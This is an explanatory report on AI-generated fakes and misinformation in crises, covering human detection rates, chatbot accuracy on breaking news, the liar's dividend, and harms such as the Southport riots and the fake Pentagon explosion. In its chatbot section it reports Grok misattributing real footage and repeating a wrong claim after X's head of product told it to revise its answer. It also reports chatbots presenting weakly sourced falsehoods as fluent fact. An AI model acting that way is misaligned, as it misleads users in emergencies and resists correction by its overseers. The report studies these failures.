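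A fake's reach depends on who posts it as well as how it was made. According to Stockwell's submission, Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, posted an AI-generated image of missile strikes during the 2025 conflict between Israel and Iran, and it received over 6 million views. With his following, he could have reached a large audience with an image made without AI.

### Whether people believe them

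People are poor at telling AI-made media from real media. *Human Performance in Detecting Deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) pooled 56 papers with about 86,000 participants and estimated average accuracy at 55.5 percent, with a margin of error that included the 50 percent expected from guessing. *How Good Are Humans at Detecting AI-Generated Images?* (Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, 2025) analysed an online quiz in which more than 12,500 people made about 287,000 judgements and were right 62 percent of the time. They did best with portraits and struggled with natural and urban landscapes, so fake pictures of floods and ruined streets may be especially hard to spot.

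Accuracy is probably lower during a real crisis than in the quiz. Quiz players know that some pictures are fake and look for flaws, while someone scrolling for news of an attack has had no such warning. Image generators have also improved since researchers made the test images.

Being hard to detect does not make a fake persuasive, however. On realism alone, the best AI fake can only equal recycled footage.

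The Bondi image also suggests that a fake can spread widely without being very good. The lettering on Ostrovsky's shirt was unreadable, the bloodstains did not match those in television footage, and tripod legs in the background hovered above the ground. People who already suspected a staged attack may not have looked closely, and others may have shared it as a joke or an insult. Nobody has measured how many viewers believed it.

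Readers' comments can show that some people believed a fake. Australians commented under the fake pictures of Haines to congratulate her on leaving hospital, and Driver concludes that many thought the photographs were genuine. Those commenters clearly did, unless some of the accounts were inauthentic. But the comments don't show what share of viewers believed the pictures, because people who recognise a fake often just scroll past.

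Wack and colleagues come closest to an experiment on persuasion. They found that a propaganda campaign produced more articles after adopting AI, with no detectable loss of credibility. Their study tested written propaganda, and a similar study of AI pictures from the first day of a crisis would be valuable.

### Is supply or demand the limit?

Simon, Altay and Mercier make the best-known sceptical argument in *Misinformation Reloaded?* (2023), which responds to fears that generative AI will increase the quantity of misinformation, improve its quality and personalise it. On quantity, they argue that falsehoods are already plentiful and that most people see few of them because they get their news from mainstream sources. A small minority who seek out misinformation consume most of it, and they already have more than they can read, so extra supply would mostly go unread.

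On quality, they point out that producers of misinformation could already edit photographs but usually did not bother, because crude methods worked. Personalised falsehoods still have to reach their targets, and there is limited evidence that tailored messages persuade much better than general ones. In all three cases, they expect limited demand and distribution to hold back misinformation more than the difficulty of making it.

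The argument about quantity is weakest during a crisis because it assumes that reliable news meets most of the demand, as it does in ordinary times. When there is an information gap, supply can run short, at least for a specific picture. No photograph existed of a survivor staging his wounds or of the couple in the Place de la République, and someone used AI to make both images.

Even here, both stories could spread without the fakes. In the YouTube video that McGuirk describes, four men argue that Ostrovsky was an actor and mention make-up when discussing his bleeding head. The Russian report about the couple relied only on a magazine article. AI supplied pictures for claims that already had an audience, which fits the sceptics' view that demand comes first.

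Distribution has also become less of an obstacle than the sceptics assumed in 2023. People running a page in Sri Lanka or Vietnam can now seek an Australian audience without reporters or much knowledge of the country. Platforms can show a post to people who have never heard of its author, and advertising or engagement income gives the page's owners a reason to try every day. Lower costs matter more under these conditions, because a producer can publish a hundred fakes and profit from the few that spread. Getting attention is still difficult, as the gap between the two Ostrovsky pictures suggests.

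The sceptics' argument about quality has held up best. The Bondi fake spread despite visible errors, and AI still accounts for a minority of the false material that fact-checkers examine. Their argument about personalisation has not been tested in a real crisis, because the crisis fakes documented so far showed everyone the same picture.

It is still unknown how much AI adds to the total amount of false content people see in a crisis. An AI video of a flood may be one more falsehood in someone's feed, or it may replace an old clip they would otherwise have seen. Fact-checkers' counts cannot show which is happening. Researchers would need to record what a panel of ordinary users saw before and during a crisis and check how much of it was false, whether or not it was made with AI.

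## What happens when chatbots and AI tools are used to follow breaking news?

Chatbots now answer most questions about the day's news correctly. They do much worse on the questions people ask during a crisis, such as whether an unconfirmed report is true or what a video shows. They have identified fakes as real and wrongly said that real footage came from somewhere else. People also dismiss real evidence on their own, because they know AI can produce convincing pictures.

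### How an answer goes wrong

A chatbot must search the web for anything newer than its training data, but it does not always do so. US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. When Wired magazine asked ChatGPT about the capture hours later, the answer began "That didn't happen". The model's training data ended in September 2024, according to CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026).

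Researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center put the same question to ChatGPT on 5 January and got the right answer, because this time the chatbot searched the web. Its makers are unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the researchers blamed the earlier error on the step that decides when to search. Searching costs money and slows the reply, so chatbots don't search for every question. Software predicts from the wording and context whether the training data is enough to answer the question, and the companies don't disclose how it does this.

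Perplexity, a chatbot that advertises real-time search, also got the Maduro question wrong, and added that sensational claims about it probably came from misinformation. Anyone who had heard the true news could have concluded the news was a hoax.

In the first hours after an event, a chatbot that searches the web depends on what is already online. Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich has found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce, as they are during an information gap, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). In June 2025, the month of the war between Israel and Iran, the 11 chatbots tested by NewsGuard (2025) repeated a false claim or gave no answer 40 percent of the time. NewsGuard attributed this to false claims spreading before accurate reports appeared.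 The rate fell to 25 percent the next month, according to NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025).

Even when good reports exist, a chatbot may pick the wrong one. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) classifies 1,497 errors that six chatbots made on questions about current news. In 71.5 percent of them, the chatbot had found nothing relevant or had answered from a similar source with different details. In a flood, for example, a chatbot could give the death toll for a whole region to someone who asked about one village.

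The chatbot then turns what it found into a fluent paragraph. A page of search results at least shows the reader that a story comes only from unfamiliar websites, but a written answer can hide that. In NPR's test, Meta AI repeated a false story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France and credited it to the magazine Le Point. Le Point had never published the story, and pro-Russian sites had spread a video imitating the magazine's branding. Meta AI mentioned only in its sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation.

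A question can also mislead the chatbot. Suzgun and colleagues changed one detail in questions about real news. For instance, one altered question took a report's description of nine people killed in an avalanche and applied it to the six survivors. Four chatbots that had scored between 88 and 96 percent on accurate questions scored between 19 and 70 percent on the altered ones. GPT-5 accepted the false detail 64 percent of the time. The test used only 100 English questions per chatbot, and it exaggerates how often ordinary users would be misled because another AI model wrote the questions to be misleading. But people in a crisis often ask why something happened before they know whether it did, so their questions may also contain false details.

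### Grok as a wartime fact-checker

Grok has the longest public record of such errors, partly because it answers publicly on X, where anyone can count them. X made Grok free to all users in March 2025, and Grok made its mistake about the Sudanese airport footage that May.

The best measurement, from the following month, is DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025), which examined Grok's replies about an AI-generated video of a destroyed airport. The video had more than 6.8 million views. Users tagged Grok 353 times under the post, and it replied 312 times. Before a crowd-sourced note appeared, 31 percent of its replies wrongly said the video showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport. Others placed the airport in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran, and some cited text that did not appear in the video. Grok sometimes gave opposite answers within the same minute.

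This inconsistency makes it easy to find support for a fake. If each reply has a 31 percent chance of confirming the video, and the replies are independent, the chance that at least one of three confirms it is

1 − 0.69³ ≈ 0.67

A user who wants the video to be real can ask a few times and post a screenshot of the answer they like.

After the crowd note appeared, Grok cited it 67 times as evidence that the video was fake, although some later replies still treated the video as real. Grok also said that an AI-generated video of buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv was real, citing CBS News, Newsweek and CNN. Those outlets had reported accurately on the war, but their reports did not show that this video was real. Grok did better with a text claim that an Iranian general was an Israeli agent living safely in Israel. In more than 170 replies, it consistently answered that it could not verify the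 claim.

After Charlie Kirk was shot in September 2025, Grok falsely stated that the shooter had been identified as a registered Democrat living in Utah and attributed this to major news outlets, according to Stockwell. Readers who trusted those outlets had little reason to doubt the answer.

Mentions of Grok on X rose from a daily average of 1.27 million to 1.8 million on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war on Iran, according to RTÉ's *Grok spreads Iran misinformation after Musk backs it for fact-checking*. Five days later Elon Musk, who owns X, encouraged people to use Grok to "fact check" any post. On 8 March Grok described a fire at Glasgow's Central Station as one in Tel Aviv, and later as a Tel Aviv fire from 2024.

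Alex Mahadevan, who runs a media literacy project at the Poynter Institute, told the Iranian fact-checking group Factnameh that Grok guesses what an image shows based partly on the words of the question. This helps explain some of its wrong answers. Factnameh's *Grok Amplifies Misinformation as Users Turn to it for Iran War* found that users who asked about one AI-generated video of falling missiles got different wrong answers in different languages. In English, Grok called it real footage of Iranian strikes on Israel, and in Arabic it linked the video to Gaza. Mahadevan recommends asking a chatbot to read visible text or describe only what it can see, instead of asking "Is this real?"

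### Do newer models do better?

Newer models are better at finding facts that reputable outlets have already published. Suzgun and colleagues asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC reports between 9 and 22 February 2026. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, got 95.6 percent right. The best systems scored about 60 percent on a comparable test in 2022 and in the low 80s in 2024. With web search switched off, accuracy on the North American questions fell by 31 to 46 percentage points, so the chatbots' accuracy depends heavily on search.

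Two other tests in 2026 were closer to how people use chatbots. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* checked 12,542 answers from four chatbots for factual errors. Forum AI's separate figure for breaking news comes from Statement's *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics*. In July, NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots 30 questions about 15 Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods.

| Test in 2026 | What counted as a failure | Failure rate |
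|---|---|---|
| Suzgun and colleagues, multiple choice | Wrong option | 12% |
| Suzgun and colleagues, open answers | Wrong answer | 29–30% |
| Forum AI, all questions | At least one factual error | 30% |
| Forum AI, breaking news | At least one factual error | 44% |
| NPR and NewsGuard | No clear rebuttal of a falsehood | about 25% |

The multiple-choice figure is the least relevant to a crisis, because real users do not choose from five options. The open-answer figure comes from a single day in April but uses the same kind of question. Forum AI counts any error in an answer, even a wrong date, so longer answers are more likely to fail. It also used AI models to mark the answers, after adjusting them until they agreed with a panel of experts 86 percent of the time.

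Forum AI provides the only direct comparison between breaking news and other subjects. It found an error rate of 44 percent on breaking news questions and 26 percent on questions it classed as "evergreen". Some of the gap may exist because breaking news questions call for more names and numbers. Still, the gap is consistent with a 2025 finding by European broadcasters, reported in Tech Brew's *News summaries from AI chatbots have major accuracy problems* (2025), that assistants had particular trouble with fast-changing stories, even after those stories had settled.

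These tests rank the chatbots differently. Forum AI found errors in 9 percent of ChatGPT's answers and 43 percent of Grok's. In Suzgun and colleagues' main test, Grok 4 came second, scoring 95 percent, and GPT-5 came fifth, scoring 85 percent. The two tests used different versions of the chatbots, and Forum AI checked whole answers for mistakes, while Suzgun and colleagues tested whether a chatbot could find one published detail.

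NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that chatbots repeated false claims 18 percent of the time in August 2024 and 35 percent a year later. Over the same period, as the chatbots gained web search, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31 percent to zero, and the share of false claims they debunked rose from 51 to 65 percent. They gave more right answers and more wrong ones. In a crisis, this change does more harm than good, since a chatbot that declines to answer at least leaves the user to look elsewhere.

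NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) gives a rate of more than 28 percent for January 2026. That audit used ten claims, so one unusually hard claim could move the result by several points. The chatbots debunked 75 percent of claims in July 2025 and about three quarters in NPR's test a year later, which used different claims and fewer chatbots.

NPR also checked search engines, counting a failure when every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood. By a similar standard, chatbots failed less often than search engines, while the AI summaries above search results failed more often. This is good evidence that a chatbot can be a reasonable place to start. But the falsehoods first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026, so many were weeks or months old and fact-checks were available. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well these tools work in the first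 few hours.

From February 2026, Full Fact's reporters asked several chatbots about each claim just before publishing a fact-check of it, and in five months they recorded 39 major errors. Grok appears in 23 of the 33 errors they list from before publication. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest of the three Gemini models tested, appears in seven, compared with 11 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and ten for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The newest model seems to do better, but Full Fact doesn't give the number of questions it asked, so nobody can calculate error rates from these counts.

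Google objected that Full Fact had used outdated models through a developer channel, and said its website debunked the same claims when Google repeated the test. By then Full Fact had contacted the company, and many of the fact-checks were online. OpenAI objected that the questions linked to social media posts instead of including the pictures. That could matter a good deal, since a chatbot that can't open a link must guess from the text.

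Accuracy also varies with language. All six chatbots that Suzgun and colleagues tested did worst in Hindi, averaging 79 percent compared with 89 to 91 percent in the other five languages. When asked in Hindi, they often relied on English sources that gave different details, and they had trouble with village-level events. Part of the gap was because the BBC's Hindi service covers more local news. The researchers also sent their questions from the United States, which may have steered the searches towards English. But people caught in a disaster mostly need local facts, which are often reported only in the local language.

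### Why an enhanced photograph shows someone else

Users described their AI-sharpened pictures of the Kirk suspect as "high-quality" versions of the FBI's originals, according to Stockwell. The tools changed the man's face and shirt because of how upscaling works.

A face that covers 20 by 20 pixels in a security camera picture has 400 pixels. Enlarged to eight times the width and height, it has 25,600, so the software has to work out the other 98 percent. Ordinary enlargement blends neighbouring pixels, so the face stays blurred. An AI upscaler, usually trained on many sharp photographs paired with degraded copies, adds the kind of detail that tends to go with a given blur.

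But many different faces produce the same blur. If four neighbouring pixels have an average brightness of 100, all four could be 100, or two could be 50 and two 150. The original values can't be recovered from the average, so the tool fills in detail typical of its training pictures. The result is a believable face that may not be the suspect's, and nothing in the picture shows which parts the tool added.

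A blurred picture of a suspect is therefore more useful for a search than a sharpened one. Someone who knows the suspect might recognise his build and clothes in the original, but rule him out if the sharpened version shows the wrong jaw or shirt. Someone else may happen to match the invented face, and Stockwell warns that the public could target the wrong person.

### Real evidence dismissed as fake

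On 28 February 2026, US strikes hit a primary school in Minab, southern Iran. Iranian authorities put the dead at around 170, most of them children. Days later, Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small, freshly dug graves, and some opposition accounts in the Iranian diaspora immediately called it AI-generated. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment, reports that later checks confirmed the photograph was authentic.

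Chatbots added to the confusion. Grok told users that footage from the school showed a 2014 attack in Peshawar, Pakistan, according to Factnameh, or a 2021 attack in Kabul, according to a Catalan broadcaster cited by RTÉ. It also said the graves were in Jakarta. But when Full Fact asked about a fake image of an Iranian children's funeral, Grok and Gemini 2.5 Pro both described it as real.

Grok also told users that a real video of burning drainage canals in Tehran showed a California wildfire from 2017. X's head of product told it to revise its answer to match a crowd note, but it repeated the claim. In August 2025 it had said that a photograph of Mariam Dawwas, a starving nine-year-old in Gaza, showed a Yemeni child in 2018. A French politician who had shared the photograph then faced public accusations of spreading disinformation.

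People can also use AI to make false evidence that a real event was staged. In early November 2026 heavy rain flooded thousands of tents in Gaza, and a collapsing sand dune killed three children and their pregnant mother. Driver's *AI image attempts to cast doubt on Gaza flooding hardship* describes a picture of a film crew shooting children in an artificial pool. An Israel-based Facebook account posted it on 14 November, labelled as AI content. Two days later another post presented it as proof that the media could not be trusted and said it had been "verified as genuine and not AI". A hidden watermark showed that someone had made or edited it with OpenAI's software.

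The Gaza picture and the fake picture of the Bondi survivor in make-up both use an invented scene to discredit real suffering. The accusation against the Minab photograph didn't need an invented picture and relied only on the public's knowledge that such pictures can be faked. Driver gives no figures for how many people saw or believed the Gaza picture.

### What is known about the liar's dividend

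The liar's dividend is the advantage people gain by dismissing real evidence as fake when convincing fakes are known to exist. The cases above show that people make such accusations, but not that anyone gains from them. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2025), a study of Sudan's civil war, comes closer to measuring this gain. It sorted the most-liked replies to posts on X by whether the people replying believed the posts.

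In July 2023 the politician Mubarak Ardol claimed that a leaked recording of him was AI-generated, although it was authentic. Of 105 replies, 91.4 percent rejected his claim and 1.9 percent accepted it. The most common reason for rejecting it was that the recording, with its inside jokes and overlapping voices, was too intricate to be AI-generated. Others distrusted Ardol. His denial seems to have failed, at least with these commenters. Voice generators have improved since then, so intricacy would be weaker evidence of authenticity today.

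Replies to one fake recording show that people can be sceptical without being skilled at spotting fakes. In March 2024 the British broadcaster Jonny Gould posted an AI-generated recording in which Sudan's army chief seemed to order attacks on civilians. Of 106 replies, 82.1 percent expressed distrust, but only about a tenth of the reasons concerned AI or fakery. The most common reason was distrust of Gould, and some people accepted the recording as real but defended the apparent orders. Many of the sceptics might have believed the recording if it had suited their politics.

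The army's supporters also spread a rumour that Hemedti, who leads the rival paramilitary force, was dead and that videos of him were fake. Mohamed cites a survey by the fact-checking organisation Beam Reports of 378 people who had seen a video of Hemedti after hearing the rumour. About 47 percent disbelieved the video or were unsure. This is the most direct figure for doubt about real footage in a war, but it does not measure how much of that doubt was due to AI. Other explanations for the videos included a body double and a twin.

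Mohamed acknowledges that replies are a rough guide to what people believe, because those who comment may be more political than those who only read. A single researcher classified the replies, and no one else checked the coding.

Controlled experiments on the liar's dividend have studied political scandals. In surveys of more than 15,000 Americans, the political scientists Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno found that politicians gained support by falsely claiming that a written report of a scandal was misinformation. The tactic had little effect when the scandal was shown on video. Those results, published in 2024, may not hold now that convincing AI video is common.

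The claim that AI has made people in a war zone doubt real danger is still an inference. Alimardani and Rigot describe Iranians in June 2025 who thought the government was exaggerating the death toll until they saw the damage themselves, and who distrusted Israeli warnings of strikes. The two writers argue that AI deepens this doubt, but they also trace it to decades of official lying. Similar doubt can arise without AI, as it did after Pearl Harbor.

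An experiment could separate the two causes. Researchers would show people a real photograph from a recent disaster, followed by a reply calling it AI-generated, a reply calling it staged, or no reply. If the AI accusation reduced belief in the photograph more than the older accusation of staging, the difference would measure what AI has added.

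## What harm have false claims in a crisis caused?

False claims made during crises have interrupted disaster relief, lowered share prices for a few minutes and very probably helped riots spread across England. The evidence that they cause a lasting loss of trust is much weaker. AI's role is clearest in the fall in share prices, the briefest of these harms.

A false claim causes harm if less harm would have happened without it. Researchers can't observe the same event without the claim, so they have to infer its effect from the order of events, the reasons people give for their actions, and similar events in which the claim was absent. The table grades the evidence on four kinds of harm, excluding money lost to scams.

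| Harm | Main case | Did false claims contribute? | Did AI add to it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | Riots after the Southport attack, 2024 | Very probably, by an unknown amount | Possibly a little |
| Obstructed relief | Hurricane Helene, 2024 | Yes, for a few days in one area | No sign of it |
| Financial shock | Fake Pentagon explosion, 2023 | Probably, for about five minutes | Yes, the picture was probably AI-made |
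| Lost trust | Experiments with news readers | Slightly in experiments, unclear in real crises | Slightly in experiments |

### The Southport attack and the false name

Shortly before noon on 29 July 2024, 17-year-old Axel Rudakubana attacked a children's dance class with a knife in Southport, north-west England. He killed three girls, Bebe King, Elsie Dot Stancombe and Alice Da Silva Aguiar, and injured eight other children and two adults. The police arrested him but could not publish his name because of his age.

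*Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms* (2025), a report by British MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, found that within hours people were falsely posting that the attacker was a Muslim asylum seeker called "Ali Al-Shakati". The Home Affairs Committee, which examined the police response, concluded that the lack of official information "created a vacuum where misinformation was able to grow".

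Channel3Now published an article that combined the false name with genuine extracts from police statements. ITV News (2024) reports that the article described the suspect as an asylum seeker who had come by boat the year before and was on "an MI6 watch list". Within an hour, 270 accounts on X had mentioned the name, with nearly 3 million views. X listed it under "Trending in the UK", and TikTok offered it as a suggested search. Channel3Now probably did not invent the name. A woman accused of being the first to post it told the BBC that she had seen it in an earlier post, since deleted.

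Some of the published figures for the name's reach are unreliable. The committee repeats an estimate that people saw it 420,000 times across social media. That can't be right if X alone produced nearly 3 million views in an hour, so the 420,000 probably counts posts. The committee's "potential reach" of 1.7 billion people, about 25 times the UK population, comes from adding up the followers of accounts that mentioned the name. A better figure is the 155 million views that false or unfounded claims about the attacker received on X between 29 July and 9 August, although it includes repeat views and readers abroad.

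On 30 July Merseyside Police announced that the name circulating online for the Southport stabbings suspect was wrong (Full Fact, *Incorrect name for Southport stabbings suspect circulates online*). That evening a crowd in Southport attacked police officers and the town's mosque. The Mixed Migration Centre estimates in *Fake News-Driven Anti-Migrant Riots and Protests in the UK* (2024) that 29 anti-immigration demonstrations and riots had taken place in 27 towns and cities by 7 August. In Rotherham, rioters tried to set fire to a hotel that housed migrants. By 22 January 2025 the police had arrested 1,804 people and charged 1,071, according to *An inspection of the police response to the public disorder* by HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales.

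### Who ran Channel3Now

The BBC's *The real story of the news website accused of fuelling riots* traced several people linked to Channel3Now and described a commercial operation that collected crime news and made money on social media. It found no evidence that the Russian state was behind the site. People had suspected Russian involvement because the site's YouTube channel contained old Russian videos, but the site's management said it had bought the channel from a Russian seller. Pro-Kremlin channels on the messaging app Telegram did share the false story afterwards.

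It is less certain that AI wrote the article. Regent (2026), in *False information spread following Southport stabbings made by AI for profit*, quotes the Alan Turing Institute's conclusion that AI-generated misinformation, "with minimal human editorial oversight", played a role after the murders. The institute based this partly on the AI "passive income" service that the operators used to set up the site. Stephanie Lamy, a disinformation analyst, also thought the mix of real police statements and a false name pointed to software that harvests posts and news reports.

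These inferences are reasonable, but the article had no byline, and a hurried freelancer could have produced the same mixture. A man calling himself Kevin answered the BBC's questions for the site. He claimed that more than 30 people worked for it and called the false name an error.

A single story of this kind earns very little. X users with fewer than half a million followers estimate the income at $10 to $20 per million views. At that rate, the nearly 3 million views in the first hour would have earned $60 at most, even if one account had collected them all. Advertising on the website may have paid more. On 31 July, Google stopped the site earning money from its advertising, but it did not tell the MPs how much the advertising had made. A site that depends on such small sums has to publish many stories, so it has little time to check them.

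### Would the riots have happened anyway?

The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee concluded that online activity "played a key part in driving the unrest and violence". The police inspectorate gave online activity less weight. After more than 210 interviews, it found that no single factor explained the disorder and listed deprivation, austerity, migration policy and falling trust in the police among the main causes. It said the murders triggered the violence and online content "further influenced" it. It found no compelling evidence that any group had planned or coordinated the riots.

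The MPs were investigating social media and took most of their evidence from people who study social media or campaign about it, while the inspectors were reviewing the police. Neither group tried to estimate how many riots there would have been without the false claims.

The choice of targets is good evidence that the false story mattered. The first crowd attacked a mosque, though Rudakubana was born in Wales and was not a Muslim. Only the false story, which named a Muslim attacker, connected the case to Muslims. People hostile to Muslims might have chosen the same target anyway, but it is hard to believe that the story made no difference.

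Other causes clearly contributed too. The VOA's *How a network of falsehoods helped inflame Britain's anti-immigrant riots* notes that the riots continued after the authorities published the killer's real name on 1 August. The following weekend was among the most violent. Some people may not have seen or believed the correction, and others were probably angry about immigration regardless of who the killer was. Researchers at the University of Liverpool point to local conditions such as deprivation, and count 253 protests outside hotels in 2022, twice as many as in 2021.

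An earlier riot in Dublin suggests that unrest can start without an invented suspect. In November 2023 a knife attack outside a school injured three young children, and people posted that the attacker was Algerian. The suspect did come from Algeria, though he had lived in Ireland for about 20 years. Rioting began the same evening.

Testimony from rioters is scarce, but the Children's Commissioner's *Children's involvement in the 2024 riots* concludes that its interviews with children do not support the idea that online misinformation drew them in. Many described making a split-second decision to join, out of curiosity or for the thrill, and others wanted to get back at the police. According to the BBC's *Children joined riots for the 'thrill', report says*, the commissioner spoke to 14 children, while the police had arrested at least 147.

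Children facing punishment have reasons to play down racist motives. A boy who joins a crowd for excitement also may not know that a false post drew the crowd there. The interviews are therefore better evidence of why these children joined in than of why the riot started.

Munk argues in *When Lies Go Viral* that online falsehoods set off the violence and that people then posted the violence as proof that they were right. The article draws on 40 published sources, mostly journalism and institutional reports. Many of them probably relied on the same early accounts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than 40 independent sources would provide.

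Some disorder would probably have followed the murders anyway, but the false story very likely made it larger and directed more of it at Muslims. How many riots it added is unknown.

### What AI added to the riots

AI may have added a little to the violence after Southport, but one person could have typed the false name into a post in a few seconds without it. Channel3Now probably helped the rumour spread by making it look like reporting, although well-followed accounts in Britain and the United States did much of the spreading. A man in Lahore linked to the site told ITV News that he did not see how "such a small article" could have caused such confusion. His claim is self-serving, but the BBC partly agreed. Logically Facts (2024) likewise describes a site that exploited existing anti-immigrant talk.

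If AI wrote or assembled the article, it mainly made a distant crime easier to cover, as with the Facebook pages run from Sri Lanka and Vietnam.

The images and songs spread hatred more than false information. Meta's Oversight Board overruled the company's decision to leave up two images that were probably AI-made. One showed a giant man in a Union Jack T-shirt chasing Muslim men, and the other showed Muslim men chasing a blonde toddler. The "hunt down" songs come closest to incitement. This evidence does not show that any particular image or song brought people onto the streets.

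The audience figures also suggest a small role. The AI picture of bearded men behind a crying child had 900,000 early views, equal to about 0.6 percent of the 155 million views of false claims about the attacker. The comparison is rough because it sets one picture against thousands of posts, and the picture's views cover fewer days.

### Rumours and relief after Hurricane Helene

False calls for help obstruct emergency services most directly. After the Noto earthquake, for example, a false call led police to search for a collapsed house in Wajima. Rumours after Hurricane Helene also obstructed emergency services, by making relief workers and survivors afraid of each other.

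Hurricane Helene struck Florida on 26 September 2024 and caused its deadliest flooding in the mountains of North Carolina. People falsely claimed that FEMA was confiscating donated supplies, seizing land and spending disaster money on migrants. They also claimed that survivors would receive only $750, but that was a first payment for food and other urgent needs, and survivors could apply for much more.

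On 12 October, FEMA teams in part of North Carolina stopped going door to door after a warning that truckloads of armed militia were hunting federal workers. They worked from fixed sites instead and returned to normal within days. The local sheriff's office found no militia but arrested one man with a rifle and a handgun. He told a television station that he had gone there because of social media posts claiming that FEMA was withholding supplies.

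The causes are unusually clear in this case because FEMA changed its work and explained why. Officials had also acted on a false report, and the exaggerated warning about a militia probably disrupted relief more than the man did. The teams were helping people register for aid more than two weeks after the storm, so the pause probably delayed help for survivors rather than causing deaths.

The $750 rumour may have done more damage. FEMA's head, Deanne Criswell, said that false stories were making survivors afraid to register for help. If 2 percent of 100,000 eligible families had stayed away for that reason, they would have given up at least $1.5 million. Her remark is an official's impression, but it could be tested by comparing registration rates in areas that had similar damage but where the rumours spread more or less widely.

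The best-known AI image of the disaster showed a crying girl in a boat, holding a puppy. Some politicians shared it, and it may have increased anger at the government or prompted donations. Another AI image showed Donald Trump wading through floodwater. Neither image seems to have delayed help to anyone. The rumours that affected relief work were short written claims.

### The fake explosion at the Pentagon

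On the morning of 22 May 2023, a picture that purported to show smoke rising beside the Pentagon spread on Twitter. Accounts with paid verification badges shared it, including one that posed as a Bloomberg news feed. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) cites it as an AI-generated falsehood that gained thousands of shares before anyone debunked it.

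CNN reported that the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, was up 0.02 percent at 10.06 am, down 0.15 percent at 10.09 and up again by 10.11. Other news reports put the fall at about 0.3 percent. The companies in the index were worth roughly $35 trillion, so a fall of 0.17 percentage points cut their value by about $60 billion on paper. Only the few people who sold in those minutes lost money, and those who bought from them gained as much.

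The picture probably caused the fall. Gold and US government bonds rose briefly at the same time, as they often do when investors are frightened. But the index often moves by a fifth of a percent within a few minutes for no obvious reason, and investors were already nervous about negotiations over the US debt limit.

Prices recovered before the local fire department denied the explosion at about 10.27, so traders seem to have worked out for themselves that the picture was fake. Thousands of people can see the Pentagon, and a real explosion would have produced many pictures within minutes.

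Ten years earlier, hackers used the Associated Press account to post a false written report that President Obama had been injured. The S&P 500 fell by about 0.9 percent, roughly five times the fall that CNN reported for the Pentagon picture, and recovered within minutes. The comparison suggests that a trusted source can matter more than a convincing image, though the reported injury of a president was also more alarming news.

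### Trust

False claims could damage trust in two ways. People may trust the authorities less because they believed a false claim, or trust all news less because they know fakes are common.

The Home Affairs Committee argued that the information vacuum after the Southport attack had undermined confidence in the police and public authorities, according to *Quick fixes not enough to address policing lessons of summer 2024 disorder* (Jacques, 2025). That is plausible, but the police inspectorate lists falling trust in the police as a cause of the riots, so some of the decline came before them. Surveys from before and after the riots, ideally of the same people, would be needed to separate the earlier decline from any caused by the vacuum.

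Experiments give firmer results about general trust in news. In a study published in 2025 by the economists Filipe Campante and Ruben Durante and two colleagues, randomly chosen readers of the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* received material showing how hard it is to tell real pictures from AI-generated ones. Their trust in news, including the newspaper itself, fell by about 0.1 standard deviations, which would be two points on a scale of 0 to 100 where scores typically vary by 20 points.

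The same readers then visited the newspaper's website and app about 2.5 percent more often. They apparently trusted news a little less and valued a known source more. However, they had already chosen a serious newspaper, and the experiment did not take place during a crisis. People without a source they trust might stop believing reports.

Lower trust can help people when it makes them suspicious of anonymous pictures, but it endangers them when it leads them to ignore an evacuation order. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues cite a 2020 study in four countries that linked feeling disinformed to lower compliance with COVID-19 guidelines. The causation may run the other way, since people who rejected the guidelines were probably more likely to think officials were lying to them.

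Warnings about disinformation can also do damage. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues cite an American experiment in which Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch found that alarming messages about disinformation made people less satisfied with democracy. If that is right, some of the loss of trust that people blame on fakes may come from warnings about them.

### What would count as proof

To prove that a false claim did harm, researchers need to show that people saw it, believed it and acted on it, and that the harm would not have happened otherwise. Many false claims fail one of these tests. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues studied 112 Full Fact articles and judged that 66 concerned claims with little or no potential to cause a specific harm. In 24 of these, too few people believed the claim; in 19, the subject was unimportant; in 17, the claim was only slightly inaccurate; and in six, the people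 who believed it lacked the means or the motive to act.

The researchers judged that the other 46 claims had a substantive potential for harm, which does not mean that those claims did harm.

Full proof that a false claim caused harm is rare. It is easiest to get when one organisation acts on a claim and records why, as the police did in Wajima and FEMA did in North Carolina. Evidence from share prices comes close because exchanges record them continuously. Riots and losses of trust result from thousands of separate decisions, most of which leave no record. Governments have strong reasons to study foreign state campaigns, yet even for these, CREST's *Estimating the effects on the UK of state information influence* reports that there is no agreed way to measure the effects.

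Researchers could gather better evidence about riots. Bauld (2025) describes case studies that combine video, arrest data and interviews with participants in and witnesses to the 2024 riots in large and small towns. Asking rioters what they had heard before they left home would show whether the false name had reached them. Comparing their towns with others that had similar poverty and migrant hotels but no riot would then give a rough estimate of how many extra riots the name caused.

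## Can fakes be identified while a crisis is unfolding?

Fact-checkers can identify some fakes within minutes, mainly pictures that still carry an AI generator's hidden watermark and clips that were online before the event. They have no quick and reliable test for the rest. Software that classifies a video or post from its content alone does little better than guessing on realistic crisis material, so people have to investigate each item.

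### From collecting posts to alerting responders

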